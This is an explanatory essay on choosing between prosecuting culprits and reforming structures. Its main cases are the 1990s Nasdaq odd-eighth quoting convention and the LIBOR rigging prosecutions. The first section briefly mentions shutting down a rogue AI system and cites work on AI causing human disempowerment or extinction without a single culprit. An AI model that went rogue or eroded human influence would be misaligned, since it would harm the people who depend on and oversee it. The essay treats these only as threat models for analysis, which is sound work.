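# When Prosecuting or Shutting Down Culprits Is Right Despite Structural Causes

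## What it means to blame a culprit or a structure

When a large system fails, responders can pursue particular actors or change the system's rules or design. The failure may be that banks are collapsing, hospitals keep making the same fatal mistake, or every seller in a market is charging more than competition should allow. Culprit-focused responses pursue particular actors by prosecuting, suing or arresting them or, if a machine is doing the damage, by shutting it down. Responders can also combine the two approaches, but staff and time are limited, sometimes severely. In *Why Have No High-Level Executives Been Prosecuted?*, the US federal judge Jed Rakoff (2014) puts the number of FBI agents reviewing mortgage fraud in about 2007 at 120, against more than 50,000 reports from the banks. When resources are that scarce, misjudging where the harm comes from wastes staff and time that responders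 can't spare.

### Culprits, structures and collusion

A culprit is an identifiable person, organisation or AI system whose deliberate acts contributed to the harm. A shop assistant who pockets cash from the till is a culprit. The word does not imply moral guilt when applied to an AI system.

A structural cause is a feature of incentives, rules or design that would produce the harm no matter who held the positions involved. Suppose the same shop pays its staff a bonus for every extended warranty they sell and never checks whether the customer needed one. The staff will sell customers useless warranties, and a new sales team would sell just as many.

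Most failures involve both culprits and structural causes. The psychologist James Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* that nearly all accidents combine unsafe acts by the people on the spot with "latent conditions", such as understaffing or unworkable procedures, that designers and managers created earlier. At Chernobyl, the operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. The Soviet Union also had no culture of reporting near misses, and such reports might have exposed the danger sooner.

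An emergent failure is a harmful pattern that arises from many separate decisions without anyone planning it. Räikkä and Basham (2018), in *Conspiracy Theory Phobia*, give the example of people buying flats in one part of a town, after which prices there tend to rise. This harms tenants who hoped to buy there, though no buyer intended it. Structural causes often do harm without a culprit, but they can also lead someone to do wrong. A bonus for selling warranties may tempt a salesman to lie about what the law already guarantees. If he does, the harm has a culprit as well as a structural cause.

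Prices can move in the same way whether the cause is a culprit or a structure. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discusses petrol stations that raise their prices by the same amount at the same time. Each operator may have been reacting to a rise in the price of crude oil, in which case nobody colluded. But if the operators talked and agreed on a plan, they engaged in explicit collusion, which is coordination through communication or agreement. They may then have broken antitrust law, and people who knowingly fix prices risk up to ten years in prison.

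Tacit collusion lies between these cases. Firms coordinate by watching and reacting to one another, without communication or agreement. Paul de Bijl's *Misconceptions about tacit collusion* explains it with two ice cream sellers on a beach who set their prices every morning. To use invented numbers, suppose each seller earns 100 a day at the competitive price and 150 at a higher price. A seller who undercuts the other takes most of the customers and earns 220, but only for a day, because the rival then cuts his price too and both fall back to 100. Compared with keeping the price high, the undercutter is ahead by 320 to 300 after two days but behind by 420 to 450 after three. Sellers who think a few days ahead therefore both keep their prices high.

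De Bijl, chief economist of the Dutch competition authority, says clearly that this is lawful under Dutch and EU rules, even though it harms buyers much as a cartel would. The sellers need not even intend to coordinate. The same high price can come from an illegal agreement or from two sellers learning, without any agreement, what is profitable, so the price alone is not enough to tell which happened.

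### Correct and useful are separate questions

A culprit-focused response is correct if the named actors' deliberate acts produced the harm, and useful if acting against them reduces the harm, whatever its main cause. People often treat these two tests as the same. In *Assessing Responsibility*, an essay on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the philosopher John Sanders makes a closely related distinction between fixing blame and fixing problems. He observes that once investigators have replaced the guilty people, they tend to feel they have dealt with prevention too.

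A culprit, a structure, or both can be to blame for a harm. Suppose a dispatcher at a haulage firm falsifies drivers' rest records until an exhausted driver crashes. Investigators who blame the dispatcher are correct. But nobody can meet the firm's delivery contracts within the legal driving hours, and a few months after the firm sacks him, his successor is falsifying records too.

Suppose a town's reservoir runs low in a dry summer, almost entirely because thousands of households ignore a voluntary request to save water. A golf club has also been pumping at night in breach of a ban, but it accounts for only about one per cent of the loss, so it would be wrong to say the club emptied the reservoir. The council fines the club anyway, the local paper prints the story, and households start to save water. The fine is useful, and it is also fair, provided the council imposed it for the illegal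 pumping and not for the whole shortage.

That proviso matters in large organisations, where it can be hard to establish who "produced the harm". Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it becomes difficult even in principle to say who is responsible. He advises describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no single person caused all the damage from the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but particular people skipped particular precautions at the well.

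Thompson also rejects the excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Under the usual test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. The dispatcher can claim innocence under this test because a colleague would have falsified the records in his place. But the colleague and everyone else in line could say the same, so nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore modifies the test, following the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, so that an act counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other sufficient act been present. The dispatcher's act is a cause under this test even though someone stood ready to replace him, but that replacement is a strong reason to doubt that sacking him will help.

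Sanders also thinks it plausible to find a person guilty only if not everyone acting responsibly in the same position would have done the same. Before the Challenger launch, between 14 and 22 engineers at the company that made the booster rockets formally protested. NASA asked them to substantiate their fears about the rubber seals in the cold, but nobody had officially tested the seals' flexibility below 47 degrees Fahrenheit. Sanders suspects that any of us, under those pressures and with that information, might also have given in. His condition compares a person only with others acting responsibly. A responsible dispatcher would have refused to falsify the records, even if many irresponsible ones were waiting for the job.

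### Four ways a response can help

Going after a culprit can stop the act, which is its most direct benefit. An arrest or a shutdown takes effect at once, while reforming the rules may take years, and that difference matters a lot to victims of an ongoing harm. The benefit lasts only until someone else takes over the culprit's role.

Deterrence reduces harmful acts through fear of being caught and punished, so it also affects people whom the authorities never pursue. Rakoff believes that successfully prosecuting individuals deters far more than making companies adopt compliance programmes, which he regards as often little more than window-dressing. He offers this as a judge's opinion, without measurements, and some of the history he recounts is evidence against it. Prosecutors convicted more than 800 people after the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, and later convicted the chief executives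 of Enron and WorldCom after accounting frauds at those companies. Yet reports of suspected mortgage fraud rose twentyfold between 1998 and 2005. Perhaps they would have risen further without the convictions, but any deterrent effect was too weak to prevent the rise while the market in bad mortgages was booming.

A case can also set a precedent, which shows others how the law will treat similar conduct. Rakoff's example is "willful blindness". The US Supreme Court has held that defendants cannot escape a charge of acting knowingly by deliberately shielding themselves from clear evidence of the critical facts. A banker who deliberately avoided asking why dubious mortgages still earned top credit ratings therefore has a weaker excuse than he might think. Such a precedent changes the incentives of everyone in a similar position, so a case against a few people can achieve some of what a structural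 reform would. But a case can also fail on appeal. Prosecutors drove the accounting firm Arthur Andersen out of business with a conviction that a higher court later reversed, and courts also overturned several convictions over LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

Prosecutors can also compel people to produce evidence they would never volunteer. According to Rakoff, prosecutors pursue financial fraud the same way they pursue drug gangs. They find a junior participant whose guilt is easy to show, offer him a lighter sentence for cooperating, perhaps have him secretly record his colleagues, and work upwards over months or years. By contrast, he says, when prosecutors target only the company, it hires a law firm to investigate, the firm reports six months later that mistakes occurred, the company and the prosecutors sign an agreement, and the executives who committed the misconduct go unpunished.

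Evidence about individuals is valuable even to people who care only about reforming the system. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson thinks its proposals for reform suffered as a result. Its report attributed much of the failure to a lack of imagination, which doesn't identify any office to redesign. Thompson mentions that Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism adviser, complained that senior officials had not taken the threat seriously. Clarke had also lost some of his regular access to the president when the administration changed. An inquiry has to establish who decided what before it can determine whether the problem was negligence by particular people or a defect in how the White House was organised, though Thompson does not insist that it publish the names.

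The threat of punishment can also stop people from volunteering evidence. Reason stresses that safety depends on people reporting their own slips and near misses, and trusting that honest mistakes will not ruin them. He cites research finding that about 90 per cent of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. If a hospital investigates the nurse after every error, nurses will soon report fewer errors. Compulsion makes more sense where people acted on purpose and did not intend to tell anyone.

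### Scapegoats and hidden conspirators

The strongest objection to targeting culprits is that others replace them, face the same incentives and do the same thing. Reason compares unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which keep coming from the swamp however many people swat. Sanders describes the setting as a slot that stays open for the next agent.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Uber could have dismissed all of those engineers without changing that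 pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) extends the idea to stories in which AI leads to human extinction though no single human or machine is the cause.

Much of the support for this objection comes from medicine, where the typical culprit is a tired person who made a mistake. Wolvaardt (2019), in *Blame does not keep patients safe*, warns that if the system stays the same, the next person in the job will repeat the error, but she makes an exception for anyone who deliberately sought to cause harm. The exception is sensible because anyone who takes over a job can be misled by the same confusing drug label, while a conspirator's successor has to be willing to break the law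 and have the other conspirators' trust. Sanders himself concedes in a note that removing culprits sometimes fixes the problem, though he thinks this happens less often than people suppose.

The opposite error is to say that "the system did it" when particular people did. This error has some respectable philosophical support. Karl Popper attacked what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the habit of explaining a social outcome by looking for people who planned it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he accepted that conspiracies occur but thought that few succeed, since little in social life turns out as anyone intended. Pigden's reply, *Popper Revisited*, grants that the theory Popper attacked is false, but adds that no sane person holds it and that its falsehood is compatible with a history full of real conspiracies. That seems right. Popper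 gives a reason not to assume a plot, but not a reason to dismiss evidence of one, such as a recording.

Rakoff writes that if the 2008 financial crisis involved no intentional fraud by senior executives, prosecuting them would be a despicable kind of scapegoating. But if fraud was a material part of the crisis, he considers the failure to prosecute one of the worst failures of American criminal justice in many years. He declines to say which was true. In a published exchange with Rakoff, the lawyer Marty Robins argued that few if any senior executives had committed crimes. Rakoff objected that Robins had drawn this sweeping conclusion from apparently just two cases.

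The second error is tempting because the structural story is usually true, though incomplete, so a guilty executive can cite it without lying. Rakoff quotes a senior banker who recalled a decision to hold their noses and start buying bad mortgages because they wanted to stay in business. Competition pushed the bank, but someone there still made the decision. The government had also encouraged risky lending, which Rakoff thinks would make a prudent prosecutor hesitate.

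Even if the obvious suspects did nothing wrong, someone else may have. The philosopher Iris Marion Young imagined Sandy, a single parent about to lose her flat, and argued that the landlord, the owner and the estate agent might all have behaved properly. In *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, Estlund (2020) admires the exercise but asks about the people Young left out, such as officials and voters.

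For AI, the choice between blaming a culprit and blaming a structure matters because shutting down a rogue system or prosecuting a malicious user could end one kind of harm but do little against gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that this could happen without any coordinated seizure of power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats deliberate misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks as categories that can overlap, so responders who settle too early on a culprit or a structure may leave the other to keep causing harm.

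## Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s: a pricing habit investigated as collusion

Nasdaq opened in 1971 as a computerised market in which competing dealers, known as market makers, buy and sell shares. By the 1990s it was the second largest stock market in the United States, and its dealers habitually avoided certain prices, which made trading more expensive for the public. Investigators found dealers punishing competitors who broke the habit, but never discovered who started it, if anyone did.

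### How avoiding odd eighths kept spreads wide

A dealer posts a bid, the price at which he will buy a share, and a higher ask, the price at which he will sell one. The gap between them is his dealer spread. Customers care more about the inside spread, the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask among all dealers. The Department of Justice's case against the dealers, *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996), gives an example. One dealer quotes $19½ and $20¼, a second $19¾ and $20½, and a third $20 and $20¾. Each has a dealer spread of 75 cents, but a customer can buy from the first at $20¼ and sell to the third at $20, so the inside spread is 25 cents.

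Prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. If every dealer avoids the odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞), all prices are multiples of a quarter, so the inside spread can't fall below 25 cents. If the best bid is 20 and the best ask is 20¼, a single bid of 20⅛ would halve the spread, and someone who bought and sold 1,000 shares at the quoted prices would lose $125 on it instead of $250.

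By convention, a dealer whose spread was 75 cents or more quoted prices only in even eighths of a dollar, while one with a narrower spread could use any eighth. A dealer with a wide spread who wanted to bid just an eighth more therefore had to narrow his spread first, which exposed him to more trades he didn't want.

A dealer also had little to gain by quoting a better price. The US markets regulator, the SEC (Securities and Exchange Commission), explained in its 1996 report that most firms filled their customers' orders themselves at the best price on the screen, even when a competitor was posting that price. A dealer who improved his quote therefore won few extra orders and reduced what every dealer earned. This arrangement was a structural cause, since it would have discouraged price competition whoever the dealers were.

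### Two studies in 1994

Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd-eighth quotes in 70 of them, including Apple. They compared these with 100 stocks on the New York and American exchanges that had similar prices and market values (Eisenbeiss, 2002). Neither trading activity nor the other usual influences on spreads explained the difference. The comparison was a screen, a statistical test that flags data patterns more likely under collusion than under independent conduct. Christie and Schultz could not reject the hypothesis that dealers had implicitly colluded, but this is much weaker than proving it.

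Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average inside spreads fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in Microsoft shares can't have halved overnight, so costs alone had not kept those spreads wide.

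A meeting that week also influenced the traders, alongside the newspapers. The SEC's *Appendix* to its report describes how about a hundred traders gathered on 24 May at the offices of the investment bank Bear Stearns. The president of their trade association urged them to narrow spreads voluntarily and warned that regulators would otherwise force them to. Officials showed slides naming stocks with wide spreads, including Apple, Amgen and Microsoft.

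A Nasdaq rule also made the change look more unanimous than it was. No dealer's spread could exceed 125 per cent of the average of the three narrowest in that stock, so once three dealers had moved to 50 cents, everyone else had to come down to 62.5 cents or less. Some of the narrowing was done out of spite. One trader cut his spread in Cisco to get back at a firm that had narrowed its spread in Microsoft, because he knew the firm did a lot of business in Cisco.

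### The innocent explanation

The economists who doubted that dealers had colluded had good reasons. People tend to round large numbers, so quotes that are far apart will fall on quarters more often than on odd eighths. Dealers also ran risks. Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, an unpublished paper, points out that they had to honour their quotes for at least 1,000 shares, and that an automatic system for small orders could trade up to 5,000 at their quoted price before they could change it. Someone who heard news first could trade with a dealer at a stale price, and a wide spread is an obvious defence against such losses.

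Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, adds the effect of "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer whether or not that dealer is posting the best price. He found that, given this arrangement, the stocks' economic characteristics explained which price fractions dealers used. Collusion also looked impractical because any of more than 500 firms could start dealing in a Nasdaq stock at two days' notice. The Financial Economists Roundtable discussed the controversy at its annual meeting and doubted that so many dealers could sustain effective collusion.

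*Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns* (Kandel and Marx, 1997) presents a model in which the minimum price step can stop competition from driving spreads down to dealers' costs, even without collusion. In the same model, dealers can also coordinate on still wider spreads by avoiding odd prices.

Stocks that left Nasdaq help show whether wide spreads came from dealers' costs or from coordination. *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq* (Barclay, 1997) tracked 472 stocks that moved to the New York or American exchange. Spreads fell much further on the stocks that dealers had quoted in even eighths than on the others. If those stocks had wide spreads because they were expensive to deal in, the spreads should have stayed wide after the move.

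Benston repeated the test on 677 stocks and found that 21 thinly traded ones, with spreads of $1.50 or more, accounted for the whole difference. Many of the comparison stocks had begun with spreads close to an eighth, the minimum, so those spreads could hardly fall. The pattern also did not change after May 1994, when the collusion had supposedly stopped. Barclay was a consultant to the investors suing the dealers, and the dealers' association had hired Benston in 1995 to review the original studies. Benston's criticism is a serious challenge to any claim about what the convention cost investors across the whole market. It matters less for heavily traded stocks such as Apple and Microsoft, where the convention was most puzzling.

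Risk explains why a dealer wanted 75 cents between his bid and his ask, but not why he quoted 20 and 20¾ instead of 20⅛ and 20⅞, which are just as far apart. Changes in cost don't seem to explain why dealers started or stopped using odd eighths either. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) examines 67 stocks whose dealers started using them and 58 whose dealers stopped. The dealers often switched within a day, and most switches happened without a matching change in costs.

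### What the investigators heard

The Justice Department began investigating in the summer of 1994 and the SEC that autumn. The Department took more than 225 depositions and listened to about 4,500 hours of telephone calls, which existed because many firms routinely taped their traders. The SEC analysed more than 18 million quote changes and found that quotes for over 80 per cent of some 3,200 US stocks on Nasdaq's main list had followed the convention before May 1994.

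Traders described the convention quite openly. Senior colleagues had taught it to them as professional manners, and one trader thought that everybody had been following it for 30 years. Traders used a derogatory term for breaking the convention, making a "Chinese market", and one firm that narrowed spreads received anonymous calls in a fake accent ordering Chinese food. In a recorded call, a trader complained that a man at another firm was quoting in eighths and "embarrassing your firm". The calls continued after the press reports. In September 1994, minutes before a new stock began trading, its lead underwriter called a dealer who was showing a 50-cent spread and told him that 75 cents was the right thing to do, and the dealer widened his spread.

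Some dealers also refused to trade with firms that broke the convention, sending orders elsewhere even when the price was the same or worse. This hurt those firms because dealers rely on one another to buy shares they need to sell.

The best evidence against the idea that dealers simply liked round numbers came from Instinet, a private electronic system on which dealers and large investors could trade anonymously. In ten of the most heavily traded stocks, where odd eighths rarely appeared on Nasdaq, the same dealers used them 40 to 50 per cent of the time on Instinet, in trades of similar size. A better price on Instinet did not change what dealers owed their retail customers, and nobody could tell which dealer to call to complain about it.

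Neither agency found that dealers had ever met to agree on the convention. The Department argued that the convention had nevertheless become an agreement, which in antitrust law can be a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". In a taped conversation, one trader's assistant mentioned sometimes wishing to offer stock at an odd eighth, and another assistant replied that "you'd give that wish up in a second to keep the spread".

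It is less clear how far the convention depended on such pressure. The Department acknowledged that the evidence of enforcement varied significantly from firm to firm, and Benston objects that the government never said how common the damning calls were. The convention also can't fully explain spreads. A 1992 memorandum by the dealers' association put their rise since early 1989 at 63 per cent, though the convention was decades old by then. Dealers blamed the automatic small-order system, but spreads did not narrow when new rules reduced dealers' exposure to it in January 1994.

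### Settlements without admissions

On 17 July 1996 the Department brought a civil suit against 24 firms for price fixing and settled with them the same day. The firms admitted nothing. They paid no penalty because, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms with Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996), the law gave the government no power to seek one in such a case. The settlement barred the firms from agreeing to follow the convention and from harassing anyone who narrowed a spread. Each firm had to record and listen to at least 3.5 per cent of its traders' hours, up to 70 hours a week, without telling the traders when. Officials could also arrive unannounced and listen in.

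The SEC (1996) announced its own settlement on 8 August with the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which owned and policed Nasdaq. The SEC had found that the NASD knew of evidence of the convention by 1990 and failed to investigate properly. The NASD accepted a censure without admitting or denying the findings, agreed to give outsiders more say in its governance, and committed $100 million to surveillance and enforcement. The dealers also settled a class action brought by investors, for $925 million according to Benston. Neither government case went to trial, so no court weighed the recordings against the dealers' explanations.

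### Exposure, new rules and smaller price steps

Spreads had fallen well before the settlements. In the Department's sample of 224 heavily traded stocks, the average inside spread fell 27 per cent, from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996. The share of those stocks with almost no odd-eighth quotes fell from nearly 70 per cent to about 15 per cent. December 1993 was the peak month, so the comparison slightly overstates the decline. Across Nasdaq's main list, the average spread fell 15.6 per cent in the year after the press reports, from 34.6 to 29.2 cents.

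The SEC's new order-handling rules took effect only in 1997, so they cannot have directly caused these falls, though some dealers may have anticipated the rules. The term "exposure" loosely covers news reports, lawsuits and two federal investigations, and the averages don't separate their effects. Benston also cites four studies that did not find the sudden reaction of May 1994 in the other even-eighth stocks or in a wider sample.

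Dealers abandoned the convention more slowly than they narrowed spreads in the famous stocks. When spreads in Microsoft and Apple narrowed in May 1994, dealers first cut their own spreads to 50 cents and only then used odd eighths, as the convention required. According to the SEC, quotes in about 68 per cent of stocks still followed the convention in July 1995.

The 1997 rules changed the market's structure. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) report that the rules were introduced from 20 January, and that the most significant change was to include the prices dealers posted on systems such as Instinet in Nasdaq's public quotes. A dealer could then no longer offer professionals a price in odd eighths while showing the public one in quarters. In mid-1997 Nasdaq reduced its price step to a sixteenth of a dollar. *The Impact of the Reduction in Tick Increments in Major U.S. Markets* found narrower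 spreads after that change, but also fewer shares on offer at the quoted prices.

The two reforms came so close together that it is hard to say how much each contributed. Of the 677 stocks in Benston's sample, dealers had quoted 362 mainly in even eighths before they left Nasdaq, but these included only two of the 169 that left in 1998 and 1999. The convention had probably almost disappeared by the time US markets switched to prices in cents in 2001. Dealers may have remained reluctant to be seen undercutting each other for longer, since Simaan and colleagues found that they used odd price steps more when they could quote anonymously.

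### Enforcing a convention that nobody designed

The convention may well have emerged as traders copied one another, until they came to expect it as a courtesy. That would not excuse the later telephone calls. De Bijl's ice cream sellers may lawfully watch each other's prices, but one who phones a rival to demand a higher price is a culprit, even if neither of them came up with that price.

The calls also suggest that market structure alone did not keep dealers quoting in even eighths. If even eighths had always suited every dealer, nobody would have needed to complain. One trader testified that without the convention he would probably have wanted to quote odd eighths at times. So a response aimed at culprits could remove one cause of the habit, the fear of retaliation.

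Firing the callers would probably have achieved little, because firms were training their replacements in the same habits. The settlement instead bound the firms, so it applied to whoever worked at the trading desk. It let each dealer choose his own quotes and said that parallel conduct alone could not prove a violation. A dealer could keep quoting in quarters, provided he let others quote as they liked.

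This left dealers with a weak incentive to compete on price, which no ban on harassment could fix. The Department seems to have understood that. While it was still investigating the dealers, it urged the SEC to change the market's rules. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks Changes in Nasdaq Price Access* called the Department's proposals in many respects more radical than the SEC's own.

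## LIBOR: a rigged rate, and convictions that did not stand

LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was once the most widely used benchmark interest rate in the world. A bank might lend to a business at LIBOR plus 2 per cent, for example, so the borrower's payments would rise and fall with the published rate. In 2012 an official review put the value of contracts tied to LIBOR at well over $300 trillion, a figure cited by Lord Leggatt (2025) in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*, the UK Supreme Court's judgment on two traders' appeals.

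The government's cases against the Nasdaq dealers never reached trial. Britain's Serious Fraud Office (SFO), however, charged 20 people with conspiring to manipulate LIBOR or its euro counterpart, EURIBOR. Juries acquitted 11 and convicted seven, and two others pleaded guilty. By October 2026 the courts had overturned eight of the nine convictions. They overturned the seven jury convictions because the judges had misstated the law to the jurors, and no court found that the traders had left the rate alone.

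### How sixteen banks set a rate

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, administered LIBOR. Just after 11 a.m. each working day, a panel of banks submitted the rates at which they could borrow from other banks, for loans lasting from one night to a year. Each currency had its own panel, and those for the dollar, the pound and the yen had 16 members each. The association's agent ranked a panel's 16 figures, discarded the four highest and the four lowest, and published the average of the rest.

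Suppose the banks submit 5.21, 5.22 and so on up to 5.36 per cent for three-month dollar loans. Only the middle eight figures count, and they run from 5.25 to 5.32 and average 5.285. Now suppose the bank whose honest figure is 5.32 submits 5.20 instead. The agent discards 5.20 as one of the four lowest, but 5.24 moves up into the middle eight in place of 5.32, so the average falls.

| Banks that submit 5.20 | Figures that count | Published rate | Three months' interest on $100 billion |
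|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 to 5.32 | 5.285 | as it should be |
| The one at 5.32 | 5.24 to 5.31 | 5.275 | $2.5 million less |
| Those at 5.30, 5.31 and 5.32 | 5.22 to 5.29 | 5.255 | $7.5 million less |

Discarding the highest and lowest submissions limits how far a single bank can move the rate. A submission of 5.24 or 1.00 would have had the same effect as 5.20. But three banks can move the rate three times as far as one, so anyone who wants to move it has a reason to recruit other banks.

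Traders bet on LIBOR with contracts called interest rate swaps. One side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum, the other pays LIBOR on the same sum, and only the difference changes hands. Nobody has to produce the sum itself, so a hundred billion dollars is a plausible figure, and a change of a hundredth of a per cent in LIBOR can be worth a great deal.

Submitters, the staff who chose each bank's figure, could not simply look it up. Different lenders might offer different rates at the same time, and the rules specified loans of "reasonable market size" without defining it. On a bad day there might be no offers to lend at all, and the submitter had to estimate from other evidence, such as the bank's last loan, prices in related markets, or a broker's forecast of LIBOR.

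EURIBOR worked in much the same way, with a panel of up to 48 banks and a rule that discarded the highest and lowest 15 per cent of submissions. Its question was even vaguer than LIBOR's, because submitters had to give the rate at which one "prime bank" was offering euros to another, and the rules never defined a prime bank.

### Two reasons to shade a figure

People accused the banks of two different things, and much of the confusion about LIBOR comes from running them together.

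The first accusation was that banks understated their borrowing costs during the financial crisis to look sound. A bank that reported a higher cost than its competitors was in effect announcing that other banks did not trust it. Leggatt writes that some banks did deliberately submit figures that were too low, known as lowballing.

The second was that traders asked submitters for figures that suited their own positions. Leggatt takes an example from an American case, in which Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, emailed the bank's dollar submitter in London in November 2005. His traders were due to receive one-month LIBOR on about $15 billion, and he wanted the rate higher. The submitter had been expecting to put in 4.29 per cent, but put in 4.295 and wrote back to say so. The other seven figures that counted were all 4.29, so the published rate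 was 4.29063 instead of 4.29. On $15 billion over one month, the difference is worth a little under $8,000.

Lowballing always pushes the rate down, and it can go on for months. Traders' requests push it up or down depending on what the trader holds that day, so over a few weeks they may largely cancel out. A request also involves at least two people, who usually leave messages, while a bank's treasurer can lowball without telling anyone outside the bank. Anyone in that job at a struggling bank would feel the same temptation, so lowballing is much more structural than traders' requests.

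The averaging rule is a fair defence against one trader. But if all sixteen banks understate their borrowing costs by 0.10 percentage points, there are no outliers to throw out, and the published rate falls by the full 0.10.

### What outsiders could see in 2008

Three-month LIBOR normally stays close to the overnight interest rates that traders expect over the same three months, but in August 2007 a wide gap opened between the two. *What drives interbank rates?* (Michaud and Upper, 2008), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, attributed the gap to stress in the market. Banks had become unsure how much cash they would need and were less willing to lend to one another for more than a few days. Other measures of three-month rates, closer to the prices of actual deals, moved the same way. When central banks supplied extra cash, the gap narrowed in seven cases out of ten.

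This is a good explanation of why LIBOR was high, but the suspicion was that it should have been higher, and some of Michaud and Upper's findings are less reassuring on that point. Even at the peak of the turmoil, the submissions that counted towards LIBOR rarely differed by more than 0.02 points, though people in the market told them that the rates banks actually paid were varying more than usual. Banks that seemed more likely to default did not report noticeably higher borrowing costs than safer banks on the same day. Michaud and Upper took this as a sign that a bank's need for cash mattered more than its risk of default. They also noted that banks did not have to borrow at the rates they submitted, which left room for what they called "strategic misrepresentation".

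The Wall Street Journal drew a darker conclusion from much the same mismatch. According to Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, in *LIBOR Manipulation?*, the newspaper alleged on 29 May 2008 that several banks were reporting borrowing costs well below what the price of insurance against their default would justify. It suggested they might be doing so to avoid looking desperate for cash, but conceded that its analysis did not prove anyone was lying. The comparison shares a weakness that Michaud and Upper acknowledge in their own. The insurance contracts they used ran for five years, and a lender may doubt that a bank will last five years but be fairly sure it will last three months.

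In *Interbank rate fixings during the recent turmoil*, the second study for the Bank for International Settlements, Gyntelberg and Wooldridge (2008) compared LIBOR with other benchmarks for similar interest rates. The benchmarks had diverged to an unusual extent, but Gyntelberg and Wooldridge concluded that their design had worked as intended to moderate the influence of strategic behaviour. That is plausible if only a few banks were misreporting, but less so if most were misreporting in the same direction.

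Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then extended the newspaper's analysis. They compared the banks' individual submissions from January 2007 to May 2008 with other short-term interest rates, the price of default insurance and the banks' stock market values. This was a screen, like the one Christie and Schultz had applied to Nasdaq, and its results were mixed. Some individual submissions looked odd. Before 9 August 2007, the variation between the banks' figures on any given day was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sixteen banks would not usually face identical costs, though in a calm market lenders may have seen little difference between them. The researchers concentrated on the level of the one-month rate, and there they found the evidence inconsistent with effective manipulation.

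That result counts against a large and lasting distortion of the one-month rate. The study could hardly have detected a favour like the one Connolly asked for, which came more than a year before its data begin and moved the rate by less than a thousandth of a point. In the Nasdaq case, two economists noticed a strange pattern, and investigators then found telephone calls that helped to explain it. In the LIBOR case, economists found little, and nobody could have learned about the traders without reading their messages.

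### Messages, brokers and fines

Regulators in the United States and Britain began investigating in about 2008. Lowballing was easier for outsiders to suspect than the traders' requests, which came to light only gradually. As Leggatt explains, outsiders could not tell from a bank's submission whether its traders stood to gain, because that depended on the exact contracts they held that day.

He also explains how a determined trader could get round the rule that discarded extreme figures. Colleagues at the trader's own bank could move one submission, as in the worked example above, and employees of two or more banks could collude to move several. A trader could also go through brokers, the middlemen who arrange deals between banks. Submitters relied on brokers for news of what rates were available, and sometimes for direct suggestions about what to submit. A broker who earned large commissions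 from one trader might therefore pass a number that suited that trader to several banks, whose submitters might not have known where it came from. Leggatt says that some brokers were willing to do this.

Banks began to settle with regulators in 2012. By March 2018, about a dozen of the world's largest had paid a total of around $9 billion in fines, and prosecutors in Britain and the United States had charged about 30 traders, according to Reuters' *U.S. Libor trader loses UK appeal over rigging conviction*. The banks faced fines, but the British criminal cases targeted individuals, as the law firm Jenner & Block points out in its commentary *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*. Those cases all concerned requests made to benefit trading, and none of the nine British convictions was for lowballing.

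### When is a submission a lie?

The best-known defendant was Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives in Tokyo for UBS and then for Citigroup. The Americans wanted to extradite him. In 2013 he agreed to cooperate with the SFO and plead guilty in Britain, and he confessed to dishonesty during 82 hours of interviews, but he then pleaded not guilty. Ridley reports in *Britain's Serious Fraud Office on a high after Libor rollercoaster* that Hayes later told the court he had been so desperate to avoid extradition that he would have admitted to anything. In August 2015, after a 47-day trial, a jury convicted him on all eight counts of conspiracy to defraud. The judge sentenced him to 14 years, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11.

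Hayes admitted asking submitters for figures that would help his trading. He argued in his defence that a bank might borrow at a range of rates on any given day, and that he had only asked for a convenient figure within that range. He denied trying to get anyone to submit a rate they did not believe in. The judge told the jury that if a submitter had taken any account of the bank's or a trader's commercial interests, the figure was not genuine or honest as a matter of law. Since Hayes had already admitted trying to make submitters take account of such interests, the jury never had to consider his main defence.

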